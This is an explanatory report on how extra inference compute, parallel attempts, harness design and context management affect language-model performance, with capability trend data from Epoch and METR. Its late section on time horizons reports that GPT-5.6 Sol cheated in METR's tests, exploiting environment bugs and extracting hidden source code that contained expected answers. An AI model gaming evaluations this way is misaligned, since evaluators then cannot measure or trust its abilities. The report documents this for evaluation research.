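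The full system runs 16 independent threads. In each one, the model writes a program, checks it several times, and revises it in response to one of the negative verdicts, for up to 16 rounds. The system then submits the program with the most positive verdicts. If several tie, it chooses the one from the earliest round, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to damage a correct program.

On 456 hard contest problems, this single submission was correct as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts by the underlying model. The system matched that coverage without a perfect verifier to pick out the correct attempt, but it used 7.6 million tokens per problem. Sixteen ordinary attempts, at 70,000 to 100,000 tokens each, would use 1.1 to 1.6 million, so the checking and revising increased token use roughly five to seven times.

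### Coverage and conversion

Yang and colleagues give the most complete account of how much extra attempts help. They tested five inexpensive reasoning models on 350 tasks and counted every call against the budget, including those that judged or criticised an answer. The tasks were 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 office-style workflows across simulated apps, and 30 command-line jobs.

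For mathematics and programming, they split the result into two factors:

final success = coverage × conversion

Conversion is the chance that the system submits a correct answer when at least one of its attempts is correct. GLM-5, for example, wrote a correct program for 88 of the 100 programming problems but submitted one for only 55. Its coverage was 88% and its conversion was 62.5%, which multiply to give the 55% it solved. More sampling could have added at most 12 problems, while better selection could have added up to 33.

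Revision needs a different calculation, since it can damage a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and d the share of right answers that it loses. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pd

Revision raises accuracy only if p, the share of answers that are right beforehand, is below r/(r + d), where r is the share of wrong answers it corrects and d is the share of right answers it spoils. If revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, the threshold is 0.2/0.25, or 80%. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 5 percentage points, and one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. A critic that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one, unless the strong model is also less likely to spoil its right answers.

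Revision rarely changed the results. Only two of the models had context windows large enough for the test. Across their 120 mathematics results, revision gained two correct answers and lost one, and one of the gains replaced an empty answer. It also lost one of 200 programming results, after a critique ran out of space.

### What the choice of rule is worth

The programming problems came with a few public examples of correct input and output, and a larger set of hidden tests decided the score. In the simplest parallel arrangement, each model wrote two programs and submitted the one that passed more public examples. Across the five models, this added 31 correct results and lost none. GLM-5 improved most, from 66 to 81 of 100, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at 99.

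The selection rule and the reuse of stored answers make the absence of losses less surprising. If both programs pass equally many examples, the system keeps the first. A correct first program should pass every example, so the second can't displace it. The experiment also allowed identical requests to reuse stored answers, so the first program could be the same one that the direct attempt submitted. Under these conditions, the second program can't make the result worse. A direct attempt could also run its program on the public examples before submitting it, so access to those examples doesn't explain the gain.

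Yang and colleagues next had the model write three programs, then read all three and choose one. Accuracy was 8.6 points lower than with a single attempt. They later applied other selection rules to the same programs, which isolates the effect of selection.

| What the system submitted | Correct results out of 500 |
|---|---:|
| A single direct attempt | 419 |
| The better of two programs on public examples | 450 |
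| One of three programs, chosen by the judge | 376 |
| The judge's choice, or the first program if the judge named none | 437 |
| The best of the same three on public examples | 453 |
| A correct program whenever one of the three was correct | 457 |

Most of the judge's losses occurred because it failed to name a usable program. Submitting the first available program in those cases recovered 61 results at no extra cost and turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6. The fault was in a few lines of the harness, but an evaluator who saw only the original score might have concluded that extra attempts hurt these models.

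Even after the repair, the judge did worse than selecting with the public examples, which picked out a correct program in all but four of the cases where one existed. Leaving out the judge also cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. A third program added only three correct results to the 450 obtained with two programs and a free rule.

The mathematics problems had no public examples for checking answers, so the alternative to a judge was a vote. On 292 sets of three answers, the repaired judge submitted 186 correct answers and the vote 182, a difference that could easily be chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less. The judge's failures in mathematics were errors of judgement rather than software faults. Qwen3-Next produced a correct answer to 38 of the 60 problems but submitted one for only 30, because it chose a wrong answer in the other eight cases.

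Forecasts and strategic plans have no public examples either. Numerical forecasts can be combined by voting or averaging, but two campaign plans rarely match, so a judging model has to choose between them. Selection by a judging model had the weakest results in these experiments.

### Actions that can't be undone

A wrong program can be discarded, but sending a message or deleting a file changes the conditions for every later attempt. For the workflows and command-line jobs, Yang and colleagues therefore had the model draft two or four plans and carry out only the one it chose. This rarely helped. On the workflows, average success fell by 4.2 points with two plans and 4.6 with four, while on the command-line jobs it stayed the same.

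Much of the fall came from plans that never ran. With GPT-OSS-120B, 117 of 160 workflows ran into a failure at one of the extra stages, often a missing plan or a badly formatted choice, and with MiniMax M2.5, 159 did. For these two models, the experiment mostly measured whether they could follow the procedure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the strongest of the five, rose from 78 workflows to 82 with two plans. The results don't establish whether comparing several plans would help a model that follows the procedure reliably.

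When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stopped after every two steps to criticise its own progress, the number of workflows it completed fell from 78 to 55. The drop was statistically significant even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

None of these arrangements ran the whole task several times and kept the best outcome, because the study did not allow resets. In a real operation, an attacker with a copy of some software can restore it after each failed exploit and try again thousands of times, but can't reset a live network whose defenders have noticed the attack. Parallel sampling could therefore help a model a lot while it looks for a weakness in software, but very little once it is inside a network.

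### Many cheap attempts against one expensive attempt

If weaker models could match a stronger one by making extra attempts, restricting access to the best models would achieve little. Yang and colleagues compared the five inexpensive models with Claude Opus 5.5, which had one attempt at each problem. In mathematics, Opus solved 57 of 60 problems at about 10 cents each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 on its own and 52 with three attempts and a judge, which raised its cost to about 18 cents per problem. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, that cost fell to 9 cents, but it still solved fewer problems than Opus.

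The gap was much wider on the agent tasks. Opus completed 148 of 160 workflows, while the best cheaper arrangement completed 82. On the 30 command-line jobs, Opus completed 13 and the best cheaper arrangement completed 3.

Programming was the exception, but sampling contributed little to that result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 problems on its first attempt, at about half the cost of Opus. Opus solved 93, then 99 after the researchers added a software library missing from its test environment.

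These results suggest that a modest increase in budget can't replace a better model, at least outside short programming tasks. Much heavier sampling might still do so, because the experiment stopped at four times the budget of a single attempt, while the disputes over what training adds concern hundreds or thousands of attempts.

### Parallel modes in commercial products

Some products run parallel attempts automatically. Gu and colleagues describe the Deep Think version of Google's Gemini 2.5, which generates several independent lines of reasoning and then gives the user one solution, without showing the candidates or a vote. Their description does not include how many lines the model runs or how it combines them.

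OpenAI's "pro" mode is harder to classify because the promised "more model work" could mean parallel attempts, longer reasoning or both. When OpenAI's software coordinates several agents, the agents can divide a task instead of each doing all of it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines the two approaches for scientific and algorithmic problems. It generates many programs and develops them further over successive rounds.

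A published score from a parallel mode, like one labelled "high effort", is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the selection rule.

### Training a smaller model for more attempts

The number of samples a developer expects to draw from a model also affects which model it should train. The usual guideline, known as Chinchilla after a 2022 DeepMind model, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. This ratio is meant to produce the best model for a given amount of training compute, and it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward.

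Roberts and colleagues count the compute used for repeated sampling as well as for training. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Generating one token takes about 2N operations, so k attempts take about 2Nk operations for each token of the answer. With a fixed amount of compute for inference, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Including this compute shifts the best choice towards a smaller model trained on much more data.

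They checked this prediction with more than 100 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. One comparison tested two models with equal training compute on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The larger model, the conventional choice, had 455 million parameters and about 21 training tokens per parameter. The smaller had 37 million parameters and about 3,100 training tokens per parameter. Within the test-time budget, the larger model could make about two attempts and reached 27.3% coverage, while the smaller could make 27 attempts and reached 49.9%.

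The smaller models also did better on the other seven tasks, though on some of them both models solved almost nothing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the smaller model scored 0.14% and the larger one 0.07%. Further training on three of the tasks raised the scores, and the best models were still smaller than the conventional rule suggests.

All these scores measure coverage, so they assume perfect selection. Nobody can verify a missing word without knowing the original passage, and a system that chose at random among its 27 attempts would do no better than with one. The advice therefore mainly suits tasks where answers can be tested easily and reliably, such as programming. All the models also had fewer than 1 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than DeepSeek-R1, and Roberts and colleagues have not yet tested their recipe at larger scales.

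## Experiments on keeping context through long tasks

Parallel attempts all start from the same prompt, but each step in a task that lasts for hours depends on the results of earlier steps. A model keeps nothing between calls, so anything it needs from earlier must be in the text the harness sends or in a file or archive it can open.

### Why a long history is expensive

When a transformer reads a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look that token up. The server stores them in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model with 60 layers that stored 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token would need a cache of about 246 gigabytes for a window of a million tokens.

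An agent also resends its history with every call. If each of 100 calls adds 3,000 tokens, the history ends at 300,000 tokens, but the model has processed about 15 million in total. Replacing the history with a short summary after every 25 calls would cut that total to about 4 million.

Providers charge less for text that is still in the cache. *CTXAgent* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) lists cached prices ranging from a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-6 Astra to a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. The discount applies only to text before the first change in the prompt, because the server normally has to recompute everything after it. The harness therefore doesn't always save money by shortening the history.

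Larger context windows once seemed likely to make such space-saving unnecessary. In *The State of Context Engineering*, Breunig (2026) recalls the hope in 2024 that developers could put everything into the window. Windows had just grown from about 128,000 tokens to a million with Google's Gemini 1.5. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered ten million but was never widely adopted.

### What the harness keeps

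The simplest way to save context space is to delete old reasoning and keep only the model's answers and tool results. This does little harm when each turn is a separate question, but more in a long task, where the plan may exist only in the deleted reasoning. Another simple method, rolling truncation, deletes the oldest messages whenever the history exceeds a limit.

Busch and colleagues describe how two widely used coding agents compact their history. Anthropic's Claude Code first trims old tool results and writes a summary only when its context window is nearly full. OpenAI's Codex compacts at a set limit and keeps the user's most recent messages word for word.

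Notes and files are stored outside the context window and take up almost no space in it until the model opens them. Some harnesses also save the original messages when they summarize them, so that the model can retrieve them. Memory across sessions works similarly, by supplying notes from one conversation to later ones. Breunig switches this feature off in ChatGPT and Claude because it mixes notes about his work with notes about a project he is doing with his son.

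### One research task, two compactions

Suppose an analyst asks how much a navy spent buying patrol boats from 2016 to 2024. The model has nine annual reports of about 8,000 tokens each and a context window of 32,000 tokens. After the first report, the analyst adds that leased boats don't count. The harness writes a summary when the window is 80% full, which happens after the third and sixth reports.

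The first summary lists $40 million, $44 million and $52 million for the first three years. It leaves out the remark about leases because none of those three reports mentions leases. The 2020 report then gives $56 million, including $6 million for leased boats, and the model records the full amount. The second summary replaces the six annual figures with their total, $280 million.

The 2022 report corrects the 2018 figure to $47 million. The model can't apply the correction, because it no longer has the old figure to subtract. It adds the figures for the last three years and outputs $426 million instead of the correct $415 million.

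Both summaries looked adequate when the model wrote them. A harness that keeps user messages word for word would have preserved the rule about leases, and a notes file with one line per year would have kept the 2018 figure. A current flagship model could fit all nine reports in its context, but not two hundred. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that models that always followed a standing rule while it was in view often broke it after one compaction, because the summary had dropped it.

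### Instructions spread over several turns

Models can also lose track of a task while the whole history is still in the context window. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay will take to make 60 snowballs, but the user reveals only in later messages that he makes 20 an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes. The other tasks included writing programs, querying databases and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each setting.

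On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95% of their score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The test was also lenient, since a conversation ended in success as soon as any answer was correct. o3 kept 98.1% of its full-instruction score with the list and 64.1% with the conversation. In an earlier article, Breunig mistook these percentages for the scores themselves and wrote that o3's score dropped from 98.1 to 64.1.

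Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' 90th-percentile scores fell by 16%, while the gap between their 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had all the facts, make assumptions about the rest and then build on their early answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the chat models. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

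Restating every piece in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored when given the full instruction at the start. The final message put all the information in one place, but the model's earlier answers were still in its context window.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested how much harm those earlier answers do. They replayed conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and replaced each of the model's replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged". Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. In a subset of the tests, they also tried replacements as long as the original replies. The two versions gained 6.9 and 6.8 points, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the history.

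The harm seems to be concentrated in particular replies. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That share is probably somewhat inflated, because they made about six tries per conversation and a rerun can succeed by chance.

### What newer models have changed

Newer models' scores drop much less when details simply arrive late, at least in arithmetic. In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on school mathematics problems. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) used problems from the same collection, and GPT-5.5 fell only from 99.0% to 96.0%. The newer test was easier in one way, since it held back details only twice per conversation.

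Tack and colleagues also had the simulated user change details or switch to a related task. Each kind of change occurred twice, so the last row of the table combines six changes. The scores are GPT-5.5's, in percent.

| What happens in the conversation | Arithmetic | Database queries | Document search | Software repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
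| Details arrive later | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details change | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| The task changes | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Switching tasks lowered scores the most in arithmetic and database queries. In document search, late details alone lowered scores by 19 points, more than all three changes did together. The tests included only 100 search questions and 50 software repairs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

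When the user restated the complete current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after a task switch rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored for a single request. So part of the loss comes from failing to work out what the user now wants, and part from old material that still influences the answer.

Researchers disagree about how fundamental the problem is. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to a gap between what users express and what models understand, and proposes using a second model to rewrite vague messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model on its own single-turn behaviour can largely fix the simplest case, in which details arrive late.

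### Carrying out a plan that is already known

Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiments left open whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan or because they make mistakes while following a plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to plan. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

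Qwen3-32B, answering directly, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Its error rate also rose as the task went on, whereas the simple compounding formula assumes a constant rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. They checked whether the model added the right number at turn 100, without penalising it for starting from a wrong total. Even with a flawless history, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone had an effect. That effect nearly disappeared in chat models with more than 200 billion parameters, but they still made more mistakes when their history contained more. The researchers call this self-conditioning. It fits the way language models learn, because a likely continuation of a text full of errors contains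 further errors.

Qwen3 models with thinking on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to pursue the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But the setup also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, which may have reduced the influence of those turns. Removing earlier history helped the chat models too, so context management could explain at least some of the benefit. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully remove the effect.

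The researchers then named many words at once and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest chat models could handle no more than six words. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Majority voting among separate attempts helped only slightly. This is strong evidence that long reasoning helps a model carry out a procedure, as the theory predicts. A sum is an easy procedure, though, because the numbers can be added in any order, unlike the moves in the container log.

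### An agent that repeated itself

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) report describes a much longer task, in which an agent played the video game Pokémon. According to *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the harness summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini reviewed the play and pointed out apparent hallucinations.

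When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans, even though its window could hold more than a million tokens. The Gemini report calls this observation anecdotal, and it comes from one agent without a comparison run.

False information also got into the agent's goals and summaries, where it could take a very long time to correct. For example, the agent spent many hours looking for tea to give a guard. Breunig explains that the guard accepts tea in the 2004 remake but wants lemonade in the original game. Compaction can carry an error like this into each new summary as easily as it carries a fact.

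By late 2026, models had much less trouble recalling facts from a long history. Busch and colleagues ran seven recent models through sessions of 101 to 115 turns, with facts planted among programming tasks. Without compaction, the context grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens, and the models still recalled nearly all the facts. But this experiment tested whether models could find stated facts, whereas the Pokémon agent had difficulty making a new plan.

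### Models that manage their own context

A harness that compacts the context at a fixed limit can interrupt a task at a bad moment. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in Nvidia's harness. In the standard setup, the harness summarised the history at 80% of the limit and kept the initial instructions and the ten latest events. In the alternative, the model chose which events to summarise and when, and could retrieve the originals from an archive. The model also saw how full its context was and was told to consider compacting only at 85%.

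The main test, OfficeQA Pro v2, has 90 questions about US government finances that require searching a large set of documents. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 21% correctly when the harness managed the context and 56% when the model did. The advantage shrank as the limit grew. It was also much smaller on a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, probably because they need far less context.

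Other models benefited less. At the same limit, Kimi K3 scored 43% instead of 41%, with 41% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than with the ordinary harness unless the limit was large. Opus edited its context in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42% to 53% for the other three. When warned that space was running out, it usually answered instead of compacting its context and continuing.

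GPT-6.1 Sol compacted its context the most, typically to about a quarter of its previous size. It went back to the archive after 19% of its compactions, so its summaries often lacked something it later needed. The archive may therefore explain part of its gain, but the experiment doesn't separate the archive's effect from the benefit of choosing when to compact.

Busch and colleagues found the opposite for Opus. They told models to compact after finishing a substantial piece of work, and Opus did so three or four times per session, usually with summaries of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The results probably differ because the two studies gave models different instructions. When Devoto and colleagues removed the advice to wait until 85%, Opus began compacting regularly, typically at only 16% of a 128,000-token limit.

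Compacting too early also lowers scores. Without the advice to wait, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points lower than with the ordinary harness at limits of 128,000 tokens and above.

With a million-token window, Busch and colleagues' agent mainly saved money. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cut the cost of a session by 16% to 58% by managing their own context. Both models solved slightly fewer scientific programming steps in the ordinary sessions and did slightly better in a harder set. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Wonder never wrote a summary of their history, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in only one of three ordinary sessions. Each model had only three sessions of each kind, so small differences in success are weak evidence.

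These experiments suggest that context management matters most when a task needs far more text than the window holds. Devoto and colleagues simulated such tasks by shrinking the window, which may not reproduce every problem that arises in a task lasting days.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to a controlled test of persistent context. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player must discover. People can solve all of them, and the score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a person.

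ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports results for the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the visible notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which retain the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard ($ thousand) | Cost, Provider Adapter ($ thousand) |
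|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Extra-high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The Provider Adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at max effort and by 45.1 points at high effort. The model's weights were the same in both harnesses, so they can't explain the gap by themselves. Higher spending doesn't explain it either, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level.

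Raising the effort from low to max more than tripled the score with the Standard harness but hardly changed it with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, the model may have used much of its long reasoning to work out the game again after each move, which a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to do.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had proposed this explanation in July, after tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point in the same direction.

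Neither test shows how much each feature contributed, since both features changed together. Astra's score rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", which suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. If the model wrote no hidden reasoning at that setting, the gain must have come from the way the Provider Adapter preserved the rest of the history.

The weights still matter a great deal. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which combines the effect of the new model with that of the harness. The effect of the harness also depends on training, because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and the Standard harness removes context that Astra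 learned to use.

ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant for estimating what someone could do with Astra in practice.

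## Capability trends and reports of individual long runs

The ARC-AGI-3 comparison held the model fixed and changed the software around it. Records of AI progress over several years lack that control, because each new model differs from the last in almost every way. They can still show whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark stays useful for several years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper funded by Google DeepMind, introduced the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Two models that took different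 tests can still be compared if other models took both tests.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model from May 2024, has an index value of 128.8, and o1-preview, released four months later, has 135.9. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15 points a year since. At the earlier pace, the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview would have taken almost 11 months. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 31 points above o1-preview after two years, so the faster pace has lasted.

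The step from GPT-4o to o1-preview can't establish a break in the trend by itself. Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is nearly as wide as that step. The change of pace is better evidence because it is based on many models.

Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. This date is weak evidence about whether reasoning models started the acceleration, because a fitted date can be too early. Suppose the index rose 8 points a year until September 2024, jumped 3 points when o1-preview appeared, and then rose 15 points a year. If an analyst fits two straight lines that have to meet, the lines will cross 3/7 of a year before the jump, in April.

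In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of an acceleration, "seemingly driven by reasoning models". But during these years developers also changed their training data, model sizes and the tools they supplied, and none of the measures can separate the effects of those changes from the effect of reasoning.

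### How METR fits a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates instead. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

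P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>b</sup>)

H is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With H at four hours and b at 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. The people are also new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would need less time, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

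A 50% horizon does not mean that a second attempt will usually help. On METR's earlier set of tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Parallel sampling could help mainly with the tasks that had mixed results.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
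|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | At least 16 hours |

In January 2026, METR published time horizons for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 based on a larger set of tasks. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. With these revisions, GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to over three and a half hours, though the model had not changed.

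METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, so horizons grow about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The size of the acceleration depends on the period chosen for comparison. Epoch finds only a 40% speed-up in METR's series and dates it to October 2024, a month after the release of o1-preview.

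Part of the early growth in time horizons may come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models than shorter ones, so a small gain in ability could raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. The leading models crossed this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when reasoning models arrived. Above 30 minutes, Fithian found that difficulty again rose steadily with length. Horizons have grown even faster there, so the scale can't explain the growth since early 2025. But every model in the table from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards can reason at length, so that growth reflects improvements in reasoning models, not just their arrival.

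*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of written reasoning by testing models on questions from 43 benchmarks with no chain of thought. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take people roughly three minutes. The horizon for frontier models on this test has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate it grows 4-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for a horizon that doubles every four months. The two sets of tasks differ, so the three minutes and METR's hours aren't directly comparable. The gap between the growth rates still suggests that most of the recent progress on long tasks depends on intermediate steps. It doesn't show how much depends on reasoning training, because the test also removes steps that a chat model could write without that training.

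### Eleven hours or more than 270

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally scores runs that involve cheating as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate exceeds 270 hours if those runs count as successes, and is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, if METR discards them.

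Suppose a model attempts one task six times, succeeding honestly in two runs, cheating in two and failing in two. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs. On METR's longest tasks, a change like this greatly shifts the point where the curve crosses 50%, because there are few longer tasks to constrain the curve. Dropping the cheating runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting time horizons robust, and it already treated any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

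Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the standard figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. METR likewise judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. In a cyber assessment, though, a run in which the model cheats may be evidence of skill.

### Longer tasks and real work

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse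 on tasks that require judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Strategic planning is more like these tasks than like programming with an automatic test.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on their employees' use of AI to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's trend. In METR's own research, agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test. The criticism applies most strongly to using the horizon to forecast office or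 staff work, and less to the parts of cyber operations that a program can check.

A second acceleration may have begun a year after the first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version of Epoch's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's research. The measurement includes unreleased models, which may explain why Epoch's index for all companies shows no comparable jump. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's explanation. If METR is right,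 a trend can speed up without a new kind of model, which makes it riskier to credit the 2024 acceleration to reasoning alone.

### Open mathematics problems with a fixed budget

Trends provide little evidence of what a reasoning system can do with days of work and a large budget. Most of that evidence comes from individual runs, which people tend to publish when they go well. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, nobody can work out a success rate. Tao also objected that announcements often leave out the cost, the number of attempts and the help that mathematicians gave. A success still proves that the result is possible, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) accordingly calls AI's contributions to research mathematics an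 "existence proof".

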